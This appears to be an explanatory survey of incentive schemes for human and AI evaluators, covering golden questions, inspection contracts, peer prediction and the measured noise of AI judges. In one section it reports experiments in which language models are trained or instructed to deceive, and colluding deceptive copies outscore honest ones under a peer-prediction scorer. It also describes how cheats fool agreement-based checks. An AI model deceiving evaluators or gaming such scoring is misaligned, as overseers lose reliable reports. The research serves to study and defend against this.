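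Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response to a prompt, and an attentive annotator and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing it. They agree 58% of the time, while an annotator who guesses at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. In the earlier example with repeated items, the figures were 95% and 50%, so each repeated item gives far more evidence about whether the annotator was paying attention.

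*How Humans Help LLMs* estimates how many expert checks a company would need to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who attends to, say, 80% of the items. On three of the four preference datasets it examines, telling them apart with a reasonable error rate takes between 100 and 500 checks. This range is optimistic because it assumes the best possible test, which uses the exact share of people who prefer each response. On the fourth dataset, where preferences are mostly clear, far fewer checks are enough. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and experts have to check several hundred of them, the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

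The better signal also makes pay cheaper. If an annotator attends to a share η of the items and passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2, the Fisher information of a check is

I = c²/(1 − c²η²).

The quantity I is a measure of how sharply the results respond to a small change in attention. The constant c is 0.9 for the repeated items above and 0.16 for the expert. If the company wants η to be 0.9, I is about 2.36 for a repeated item and 0.026 for an expert check. Under linear pay with n checks, the company's loss compared with observing attention directly is proportional to 1/(In). The company therefore needs about 90 times as many expert checks as repeated items for the same loss.

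In this model, better measurement saves money only because the annotator dislikes risk. With planted errors, it saves money even if the reviewer is risk-neutral, because pay can't go below zero.

The case for repeated items depends heavily on inattentive annotators guessing at random. An annotator who always chooses the longer response will agree with herself every time without reading either one. Another annotator may remember her earlier answer, in which case the repeat tests her memory instead of her judgement. An expert check can detect the habit of choosing the longer response if that response is often clearly worse.

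### Known-answer questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose mixing comparisons that have a clear answer into the annotator's work and basing a bonus on the annotator's answers to them. These questions need answers that attentive people agree on, and they need to look like the rest of the work so that the annotator treats them the same way.

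To find known-answer questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which response people prefer. The company selects the comparisons where the model is most certain, and experts can then remove the doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues tested one reward model on six datasets. Among the 10% of items where it was most certain, its prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the datasets. The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred known-answer questions, because annotators can more easily identify and share a smaller set.

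These questions don't solve the earlier problem of reviewing AI drafts. If the reviewer sees the AI's answer and the AI is right 99% of the time, she can pass almost every known-answer question by approving the answer shown. To test whether she is checking, the employer has to show her wrong answers. Annotators who secretly use AI tools could cause a similar problem. The selection method favours questions that an AI model finds easy, so an annotator could probably pass by pasting them into a chatbot.

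Liu and colleagues also study how well a pass/fail bonus works as the number of questions grows. In ordinary statistics, the chance that a good annotator fails a lenient test falls exponentially with the number of questions. With the bonus, it falls much more slowly because the annotator responds to the test. If more questions make her almost certain to pass, she can work a little less carefully and still pass nearly every time.

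With normally distributed scores of variance 1 and a cutoff τ, raising quality θ slightly increases her expected bonus at the rate

B√(n/2π)·exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2),

where B is the bonus and n the number of questions. Suppose B is 1 and a unit of quality costs her 1. With 100 questions, she stays 0.166 above the cutoff and fails 4.8% of the time. With 10,000 questions, she stays only 0.027 above it and fails 0.33% of the time. A hundred times as much data has cut her failure rate by a factor of about 15. If she had kept her original margin, she would practically never fail.

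The general rate is 1/√(n log n), the same rate that *How Humans Help LLMs* proved for repeated items. Liu and colleagues extend it to a broad family of distributions with the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent answers become approximately normal. The rate therefore holds even if the company doesn't know the exact shape of the noise in each answer, although the test does use a model of how answers depend on attention. Linear pay again gets close to the ideal faster, but Liu and colleagues see an advantage in the bonus because its cutoff gives the company clearer control over the quality the annotator chooses.

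They tested their selection method on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each annotator chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were known-answer questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 annotators, these two questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

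| Type of known-answer question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The accuracy figures cover the remaining seven questions. In both groups, annotators who passed were more accurate than those who failed, and the gap was wider when the known-answer questions looked like the others. But the difference between the two gaps, about 4 points, could easily be due to chance, because with 45 people and seven questions on each side its standard error is at least about 5 points. The experiment tests whether known-answer questions identify careful annotators. It can't show whether the bonus makes annotators more careful, because everybody was offered it.

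### Second opinions on AI providers

A company buying work from an AI provider can rarely plant errors in it, but it can decide how closely to inspect the work. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of a company that buys computer code. The company can check almost for free whether the code compiles, and then pay a programmer to read it. The paper's contract sets in advance which first results lead to a second check and how much the provider earns for each combination of results. The provider then chooses which AI model to run.

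Inspection can cost as much as it brings in. Suppose a better model costs the provider 1 and brings the buyer 2, while the cheap model costs nothing and brings nothing. Only the second check can distinguish them, and it costs 1. To get the better model, the buyer must pay 1 to the provider and 1 for the second check, which leaves the buyer with nothing. Garbuz and colleagues point out that in ordinary contract models without an inspection cost, even a linear contract would secure the buyer some share of the gain.

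A buyer can save money by inspecting at random. Suppose the better model is now worth 10 and the second check costs 4. A buyer who always inspects keeps 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. If she inspects one time in ten and pays 10 for a good result, the provider still expects 1 and she keeps 8.6. If she inspects one time in a hundred and pays 100, she keeps 8.96. She can always do slightly better by inspecting less and paying more, so no contract is best. Planted errors have the same problem, since one plant in a thousand with a bonus of 500 gives a risk-neutral reviewer the same incentive as one in twenty with a bonus of 10. Like Mirrlees's extreme penalties, these contracts depend on very large payments that are rarely made, and a provider with any dislike of risk would refuse them.

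*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by largely the same researchers, proves that a best contract exists under either of two restrictions. The first is that an inspection may only reduce the payment. In the example, the buyer then does best to inspect half the time and pay 2 unless an inspection finds the cheap model. The provider is paid 2 for using the better model and 1 on average for using the cheap one. The difference just covers the better model's extra cost, and the buyer keeps 6. The second restriction is that the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate. She will then inspect at random only if the first result leaves her indifferent between inspecting and not. Under either restriction, she never pays more than she would with a fixed inspection rule, and she sometimes pays less.

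Finding the best contract can be hard. For any given list of first results to inspect, a linear program finds the cheapest payments, but the number of possible lists doubles with each additional result. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* shows that in general no fast algorithm can get within a constant factor of the best contract, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is easier if the provider has only a few models, because at least one best contract inspects no more first results than there are models. There is also a fast way to find the best contract for getting the provider to use its most expensive model, if the two checks are independent and better results are relatively more likely from costlier models.

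The paper estimates the savings on two public datasets. The first contains 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a test that compares answers with those of a reference model. The provider can use one of three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The buyer first sees whether an answer is longer than 250 characters and can then pay people to compare it with the reference answer. The paper assumes that an answer that beats the reference is worth $2 to her. Under the best contract, she inspects only the short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that beats the reference. She pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. This leads the provider to use GPT-4o and leaves the buyer with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

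The second dataset, SWE-Bench, consists of 500 real software bugs for AI systems to fix. The provider chooses among six OpenAI models, the best of which is GPT-5, and the buyer sees how many bugs the chosen model fixes in a small trial before deciding whether to run a larger one. With two bugs in the first trial and eight in the second, the buyer's best policy is to run the second trial only after two successes if testing is cheap, only after two failures if it costs more, and never if it costs more still. When the researchers varied the trial sizes, the cheapest design used three bugs first and 17 more if needed. Simple policies of this kind remained best when the researchers made the two trials correlated or randomly altered the success rates.

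Both calculations assume that the buyer knows how often each model produces each result. Adaptive contracts reduce the testing she needs after signing, but she has to learn these rates first. She can estimate them by running the models on the same tests before she signs, though the provider may also have a cheaper model that she never tested.

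## The case for paying evaluators by their agreement with each other

A company can compare two people's reports when it has no correct answers to check against, as with matters of taste or arguments too specialised for its own staff. If both people read the item carefully, their reports should be related, so each can be used to check the other. Economists and computer scientists call paying people this way peer prediction. The first such rule required the company to know the distribution of the evaluators' errors. Later rules don't, but they still require one evaluator's errors to be unrelated to another's.

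### The original rule

Paying two raters whenever they agree doesn't ensure honest ratings, as *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) explains. In the paper's example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Raters like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. Even when one rater dislikes a product, the next has a 54% chance of liking it, so a rater paid for agreement will say she liked it.

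Miller and colleagues pay a rater for helping to predict a second rater's report. The company uses her report to calculate the probability that the second rater will like the product, which is 0.71 if she says she liked it and 0.54 if she says she didn't. It then pays her the logarithm of the probability it had given to the second rater's actual report. This logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast is correct, and the company can only forecast correctly if she is honest, so she does best by telling the truth. A rater who disliked the product expects a score of −0.69 if she says so and −0.75 if she says she liked it.

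The company can multiply these scores by a constant to make effort worthwhile and add a constant to keep pay above zero, but both can be expensive. In the example, a rater who tries every product scores −0.632 on average, while one who tries nothing and always says "like" scores −0.656. If trying a product costs her $1, the company must multiply the scores by about 41.5 to cover it. If pay also can't fall below zero, she earns about $25 for $1 of work. Miller and colleagues point out that with three or more raters, the company can balance its budget by having each rater fund another's payment, but the raters must then be able to bear losses.

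This is a known-distribution design. The company must know how common good products are and how often raters like good and bad ones, and the raters must agree with it on these figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. That works if the past raters were honest and careful, which is the behavior the payment rule is meant to produce. A rater who knows something extra about her partner can also defeat the rule. For example, an employee who knows her boss's tastes may base her report partly on what she expects the boss to say.

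### Rules that don't use the error rates

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) avoids the need for these figures by using several items at once. Raters mark each item "good" or "bad". In the simplest version, a rater earns a point if she and her partner give an item the same mark. The company then takes one other mark from each of them, on two different items, and deducts a point if those marks are the same. The deduction estimates how often the two would agree without looking at the items.

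Suppose half of the items are good and each rater is right 80% of the time. On a shared item, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. On two different items, their marks match 50% of the time. Honest work therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points per item on average, and the company can pay this without knowing how accurate the raters are. If both raters always answer "good", they earn nothing, because they gain a point and lose a point every time. A rater who does this alone also earns nothing on average, because she matches her honest partner half the time on both shared and different items.

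In general, honest work earns

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)g(1 − g),

where p and q are the two raters' accuracies and g is the share of good items. The company can ignore all three when it chooses the form of the rule, but they still affect how much a point has to be worth. If judging an item costs $1, a point must be worth at least $5.56 in the example, and $12.50 if both raters are right only 70% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest running trials with rising rewards to find a suitable level.

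The factor g(1 − g) brings back the earlier problem of reviewing a reliable AI system. If 99% of its drafts are good, raters who are 80% accurate earn only 0.007 points per item for honest work, so a point must be worth about $140.

Pay under this rule is also noisy. In a single comparison, an honest rater gains a point 34% of the time and loses one 16% of the time. Over 100 separate comparisons, she averages 18 points with a standard deviation of about 7, while a careless rater averages zero with nearly the same spread. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a trade-off between how reliably a rule's scores reflect the quality of each person's work and how well the rule resists strategic reporting.

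Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each rater is right at least half the time when she tries, that raters don't know who their partners are, and that there are only two possible answers. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) allows any number of answers, C, and even raters with opposite tastes. Two raters answer at least 2C similar questions, which the company splits into two groups of at least C. For each group, it fills in a C × C table that counts how often the raters gave each pair of answers. It then pays the product of the two tables' determinants.

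With two possible answers, four items are enough, split into two groups of two. If each rater marks one item in a group good and the other bad, the group's determinant is 1 when they agree on both items and −1 when they disagree on both. If either rater gives both items the same mark, the determinant is zero, so a rater who always answers "good" still earns nothing. In the 80% example the determinant averages 0.18 in each group, so honest raters earn an average of 0.18², or about 0.032.

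If a rater randomly changes some of her answers, she multiplies the expected determinant by the determinant of a table describing the changes. That second determinant always lies between −1 and 1, so lying can't earn her more than honesty, whatever her partner does. For example, flipping one answer in ten multiplies the expected determinant by 0.8 in both groups, so she keeps only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of her expected pay. But a rater who swaps every "good" for "bad" and vice versa multiplies both determinants by −1 and earns the same as before, so the company needs some other way to tell which label means which.

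Kong assumes that the raters don't communicate, that the questions look alike in advance, and that each rater uses the same strategy for all of them. Kong's main analysis also leaves out the cost of effort. If judging four items costs a rater $4, the company must pay about $123 per unit of Kong's score before the rater does better by judging them than by not looking. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that the determinant rule may not give the best incentives for effort, and that Kong designed a later family of rules partly to improve those incentives. The determinant's advantage is that a company can estimate its square without bias from a few items, which is impossible for Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much two reports reveal about each other.

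### When everybody gives the same empty answer

A serious weakness of the original rule is that raters can earn more by all giving the same answer than by doing honest work. If every rater in the product example says "like" without trying the product, each scores −0.34, compared with −0.63 for honest work. At the payment scale above, that is about $37 a product instead of $25. No rater gains by being the only one to answer differently. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) reports that constant answers can be an equilibrium that pays more than truthful answers.

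*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes the first experimental test of peer prediction, which Gao and colleagues ran in 2014 with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Participants played a simple game repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They quickly settled on untruthful reports that paid more. Participants who received fixed pay told the truth more often.

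*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) gives two reasons not to conclude much from this experiment. Reporting took hardly any effort, so fixed pay was unlikely to make people lazy. The participants also saw only the payoffs, whereas a real surveyor would tell them that honesty was a good strategy. The experiment is good evidence against rules that pay more for an uninformative answer than for the truth, but much weaker evidence against the later rules, which pay nothing for constant answers.

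Those rules still have a bad equilibrium in which everyone skims. If a rater's partner skims, careful work also earns her nothing, because there are no honest marks for hers to match. Since careful work takes effort, she may skim too. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose including some trusted raters, whose identity even the company need not know. If there is a 10% chance that a rater's partner is a trusted rater with 80% accuracy, careful work earns at least 0.018 points on average even when everyone else skims. A point must then be worth about $56 to make careful work worthwhile, ten times as much as before.

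*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) starts from one task whose answer the employer knows for certain. Suppose each task has the same answer as its neighbour 90% of the time, and finding an answer costs a worker $1. The employer pays the first worker, who does the neighbouring task, a bonus for matching the known answer. A guess would match half the time, so the bonus must be at least $2.50 to make working worthwhile. At that bonus, a worker who finds the answer expects $2.25. The first worker then has a reason to work whatever anybody else does. The second worker, who does the next task, knows this, so the employer can offer the same $2.50 bonus for matching the first worker. Paying the second worker for matching the employer's answer instead would cost about $2.56 on average, because those two tasks have the same answer only 82% of the time.

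In their model, the cheapest contract that rules out shirking is a chain of this kind. The second worker's report contains useful information, but the employer can't use it to set the first worker's pay, because each worker's effort would then depend on the other's. Contracts in which workers check each other can be cheaper, but they bring back the equilibrium in which nobody works.

Raters may also collude openly. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside expert. These measures make it harder for a few raters to coordinate, but they don't help when all the raters can use the same shortcut.

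### Raters who copy the same AI

An AI judge is such a shortcut. If both raters paste every item into the same AI judge, and it marks half of the items good, they agree on every shared item and on half of the pairs of different items. They then earn 0.50 points per item, compared with 0.18 for honest work, even if the AI's marks are pure noise. Kong's rule fails too, since copying the AI's marks raises average pay for four items from 0.032 to 0.25. Both rules can be used when error rates are unknown, but they reward shared errors as if they were evidence of careful work.

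Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarisation task. They propose that the company label the items with an AI model itself, then apply the agreement rule separately to the items the AI marked good and those it marked bad. Within each group, raters who copied those labels always agree, whether they are compared on the same item or on different items, so they earn nothing.

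Honest raters earn less than before because the AI's label already reveals part of what they know. If the AI is also right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, they earn 0.115 points per item. The remedy works only if the company has nearly the same labels as the cheats. If the cheats share a set of AI labels that matches the company's on only 80% of items, they earn 0.32 points per item. In this example, honest work pays better only if the match is above about 94%.

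Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five kinds of language model. When the company and the cheats used the same model, people's answers were consistently more closely related to each other than the AI answers were, after allowing for the company's labels. This is enough to catch workers who copy the AI or answer at random on some items. But separate answers from language models usually remained somewhat related, so the method offers no general protection against subtler cheating. For example, a worker might answer "yes" whenever either her own judgment or the AI's answer is yes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching such strategies may require many checks against correct answers.

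### Scoring language models by agreement

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) applies peer prediction to AI systems by adapting the agreement rule to free text, where two good answers rarely use the same words. An AI overseer sees a mix of real pairs of responses, which come from the same source (such as the same document to summarise), and shuffled pairs, which don't. It decides whether the responses in each pair share a source. The score is the share of real pairs it recognises minus the share of shuffled pairs it wrongly accepts. If it recognises 90% of the real pairs and accepts 20% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.7. The deduction for shuffled pairs serves the same purpose as Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction for different items.

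The argument for this score is that a system can't make its response share more information with another response just by reworking what it already has. Robertson and Koyejo preregistered a test across ten domains. Some responses were faithful to the source and others were flawed, and attackers altered the text to mislead the overseer. They measured how often each method ranked a faithful pair above a flawed one, where guessing would give 0.50. Their method scored 0.70 to 0.77 under attack. The same AI system scored 0.54 to 0.67 when they asked it to judge quality directly. They acknowledge that the method can fail if systems add useless overlap, such as the same stock phrases.

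*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) also warns against treating agreement as the goal. The information shared between peers' answers, or between repeated runs of one system, is only a lower bound on how much those answers reveal about the task. In the earlier example, a rater who is right 80% of the time would earn 0.30 if the company compared her answers with the truth instead of with those of an equally fallible partner. Answers can also reveal a lot about a task without being good, as with the annotator who always chooses the longer response.

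*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a method closer to the original rule. A small language model, called the expert, estimates how likely one system's answer is, first alone and then after seeing another system's answer. The second system's reward is the increase in log probability. The expert supplies the probabilities that the company in Miller and colleagues' method had to estimate from past ratings. The main theorem assumes that everyone shares the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption if there are enough participants and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population.

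Researchers assembled 37,079 questions from 85 domains and hid the correct answers from the scoring method. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

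The method is much weaker at measuring whether individual answers are correct, and it gets worse with a large expert. The table gives the correlation between scores and correctness for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
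| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it is shown, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers. A company with no such questions would have little basis for choosing, and the table shows that a bad choice can reverse the ranking.

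Averaging scores over whole subjects raises the overall correlation to 0.50. The correlation is 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method is meant for work without an answer key, yet one of its highest correlations is in mathematics, where correct answers are often easiest to check.

The theorems cover a single system that starts to deceive while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four copies of the same model, instructing some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

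## How well the noise in AI evaluations can be known

Almost every pay rule described so far requires knowing something about the noise. Likelihood-ratio pay requires the whole distribution, the best slope under normal noise requires the variance, and the worst-case argument for linear pay requires the average score at each level of effort. Several large studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the noise in AI evaluations, mostly to find out how far people can trust leaderboards. They suggest that an employer can often estimate the variance, but the averages can be harder to learn.

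### Tests with an answer key

Noise is easiest to estimate when a program can mark each answer right or wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in such tests into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a system answers the same question differently from run to run. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Their variances add up to the total variance. If a system is right on a share p of questions, each result has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of its score on N independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a system that fixes half of the 500 bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, that is about 2.2 percentage points. The employer can calculate this from just the average score and N.

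The noise in a comparison also depends on whether the two systems fail on the same questions. Wang measured this noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference was usually close to p(1 − p) too. Prediction noise, which comes from run-to-run variation, usually exceeded data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise, so averaging many runs would cut the total error by more than half.

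This is good evidence for known-distribution design, but only for tests with right and wrong answers. Wang also treats the questions as independent, so the true error could be larger if groups of questions are related.

### Scores from a judge

When there is no answer key, companies often have an AI model grade the answers, which adds the judge's own errors. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a formula for this. If K judges each grade a system's answers to I questions R times, the error variance of its score relative to other systems is

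A/I + B/K + C/(IK) + D/(IKR).

A measures how much the questions favour some systems over others, and B measures how much judges disagree about which systems are better. C measures how much judges disagree about particular answers, and D measures how much a judge's grades vary when the same judge grades the same answer again. Adding questions shrinks every term except B/K, so with one judge the error variance never falls below B.

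Anand had nine AI judges score 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt settings). On questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, the real differences between systems had a variance of 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 questions, the error variance was about 0.052. Unlimited questions would lower it only to B, about 0.029, so at most about 60% of the variation in scores would reflect real differences between systems.

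The nine judges included one outdated model and one that Anand chose for its weakness. With only the six current models, the single-judge limit rises to 80% on MT-Bench, 83% on AlpacaEval and 92% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions from chatbot users. The limit also depends on the judge's task. In a smaller test with 11 systems, it rose to 99% when Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score. In these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but an employer can detect this bias by swapping the order and remove it by averaging the results from both orders.

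Anand's formula compares systems that face the same questions and judges, so a judge's general leniency cancels out. If pay depends on a system's absolute score instead, leniency adds noise that only more judges can reduce. The wording of the judge's instructions also adds noise, which shrinks only if the employer averages over several wordings.

### Which errors are largest

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the sources of variance in the final score of a safety test. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four chatbots, with five wordings of the instructions and eight runs of each. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed 44% of the variance, differences between answers within the same category of hazard 21%, and disagreements between judges about particular answers 17%. Wording alone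 contributed under 0.5%, but judges' different reactions to it contributed 12%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the questions contributed about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt about 3%. Messing had left out one prompt that didn't ask for the answer as a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Including it would have raised the wording's share to 70%. A designer who treats the noise distribution as known therefore still has to decide which conditions count as possible, as a worst-case designer does when choosing an ambiguity set.

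An employer who estimates the error only from the spread across items can miss most of it. Messing found that standard errors estimated this way were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the true variance was between 4.5 and 11 times the estimate. In the earlier example with normal noise, a fourfold underestimate turned a surplus into a loss. Collecting more items makes the employer more confident but doesn't correct the mistake. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. With one judge, one wording and 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time.

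In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) used five models both as the systems being evaluated and as the judges. When a single judge graded one answer to each MT-Bench question, the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in the average score. They recommend rotating the judges across questions, which takes no more gradings than using one judge throughout. With five gradings per question, the top-ranked system differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time with a single judge and 20% of the time with rotation.

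A judge's variation from one run to the next usually matters less. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeat the same gradings ten times at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. Two runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, while two runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. On comparisons where the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ever changed its verdict, two of its runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These changes mostly averaged out, and the same five systems made up its top five in every run. A bonus for each item therefore exposes the provider to noise that largely disappears from a monthly average.

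The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems on questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, seems to show the opposite. Asking a system the same questions again changed its score by a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points, 1.6 to 3.1 times the variation from regrading the same answers. But the same three judges did every regrading, so this comparison leaves out differences between judges. Their task was also narrow, since they only voted on whether each of 5,414 claims that experts had drawn from the correct answers appeared in the system's answer. Even so, any two of the judges reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the claims. A different panel could therefore have changed the scores by much more than the regrading did.

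Shaik and colleagues collected three sets of answers from each system, which is too few to estimate the variance precisely. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.45 estimated from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.23 to 2.8. Thirty runs would narrow the range to between 0.36 and 0.6. An employer can usually afford thirty runs, but she will struggle to find thirty judges with unrelated errors. She must also check that the repeats are genuine. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeat gradings were stored copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

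### Averages that depend on the judge

Repeating one judge's gradings, however many times, can't show whether its average score is right. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most consistent judge, but it gave the MT-Bench answers an average of 7.9 out of 10, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answers an average of 9.6.

A judge's leniency alone doesn't change the incentive under linear pay, but the judges in Zhu and colleagues' study also differ in how much their scores rise with quality. The table gives the average MT-Bench scores of the systems that the full panel ranked last and first.

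| Judge | Score of Qwen 2.5 7B | Score of Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 | 8.98 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 | 8.20 | 2.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 | 9.88 | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 | 8.68 | 2.69 |

Suppose a provider earns $1 a point and can replace the weaker system with the stronger one. The provider earns nothing extra from the change if Qwen is the judge and $2.69 more if Claude is. Part of the gap arises because the models tend to score their own answers higher, but Qwen also gave all five systems similar scores, between 7.87 and 8.02. The employer can't set the right rate without knowing how the judge's average score changes as the work improves, which the mean-only theorem assumes is known.

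### Mistakes that judges share

Averaging over several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's score equals the true quality, plus a bias b common to all judges, plus that judge's own noise. Subtracting one judge's score from another's removes both the quality and b. The employer can learn the variance of the judges' own noise from such differences, but she learns nothing about b.

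AI judges share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges, made from five small models with two grading prompts each, on questions with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. With n judges and correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

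or about 3.5 here. Suppose an employer pays for a single brief by the average score of ten such judges, each with a noise variance of 1. By the earlier formula for normal noise, the surplus is 0.39, compared with 0.45 if the errors were independent. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise it above 0.41.

Even more accurate judges can make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 92% of the time on average. Although the three models came from different companies, the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

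*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that most people didn't, so the errors lean in one direction and shift the average. When the judges were unanimous, they matched the majority 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' verdicts may be defensible, but an employer who wanted to pay for matching human opinion would still pay for answers that don't match it.

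Consistency can therefore improve much faster than accuracy. Anand expanded a test of news summaries from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges. The reliability of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but their rank correlation with experts' scores rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Whether estimates carry over to the next model

To find a shared bias, the employer needs some labels she trusts from outside the panel. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what she can do with them. If a system's true accuracy is θ, and the judge accepts a share q₁ of its correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of its wrong ones, the share that the judge accepts is

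θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

If the judge's error rates stay the same, one more point of true accuracy raises this share by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1 points. To pay $1 for each point of real improvement, the employer must therefore pay $1/J per point of judged improvement.

Fiedler measured J for the judge Mistral Large on biology questions. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The employer would have to pay about $2.60 a point for Qwen and $10.60 for Gemma. If she paid Gemma's provider at Qwen's rate, it would receive about 25 cents for each point of real improvement. The 95% interval for Gemma's J runs from −0.06 to 0.25, so she can't be sure that better answers from Gemma earn higher scores.

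Applying one set of error rates to both systems can reverse a comparison. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the estimate corrected with shared error rates made it 33 points less accurate. A method that used separately labelled answers from each system correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated the gap at about 15 points. The results were better in mathematics, where J was 0.64 for one system and 0.67 for the other with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, but sharing the error rates still produced a false difference between two systems that were almost equally accurate.

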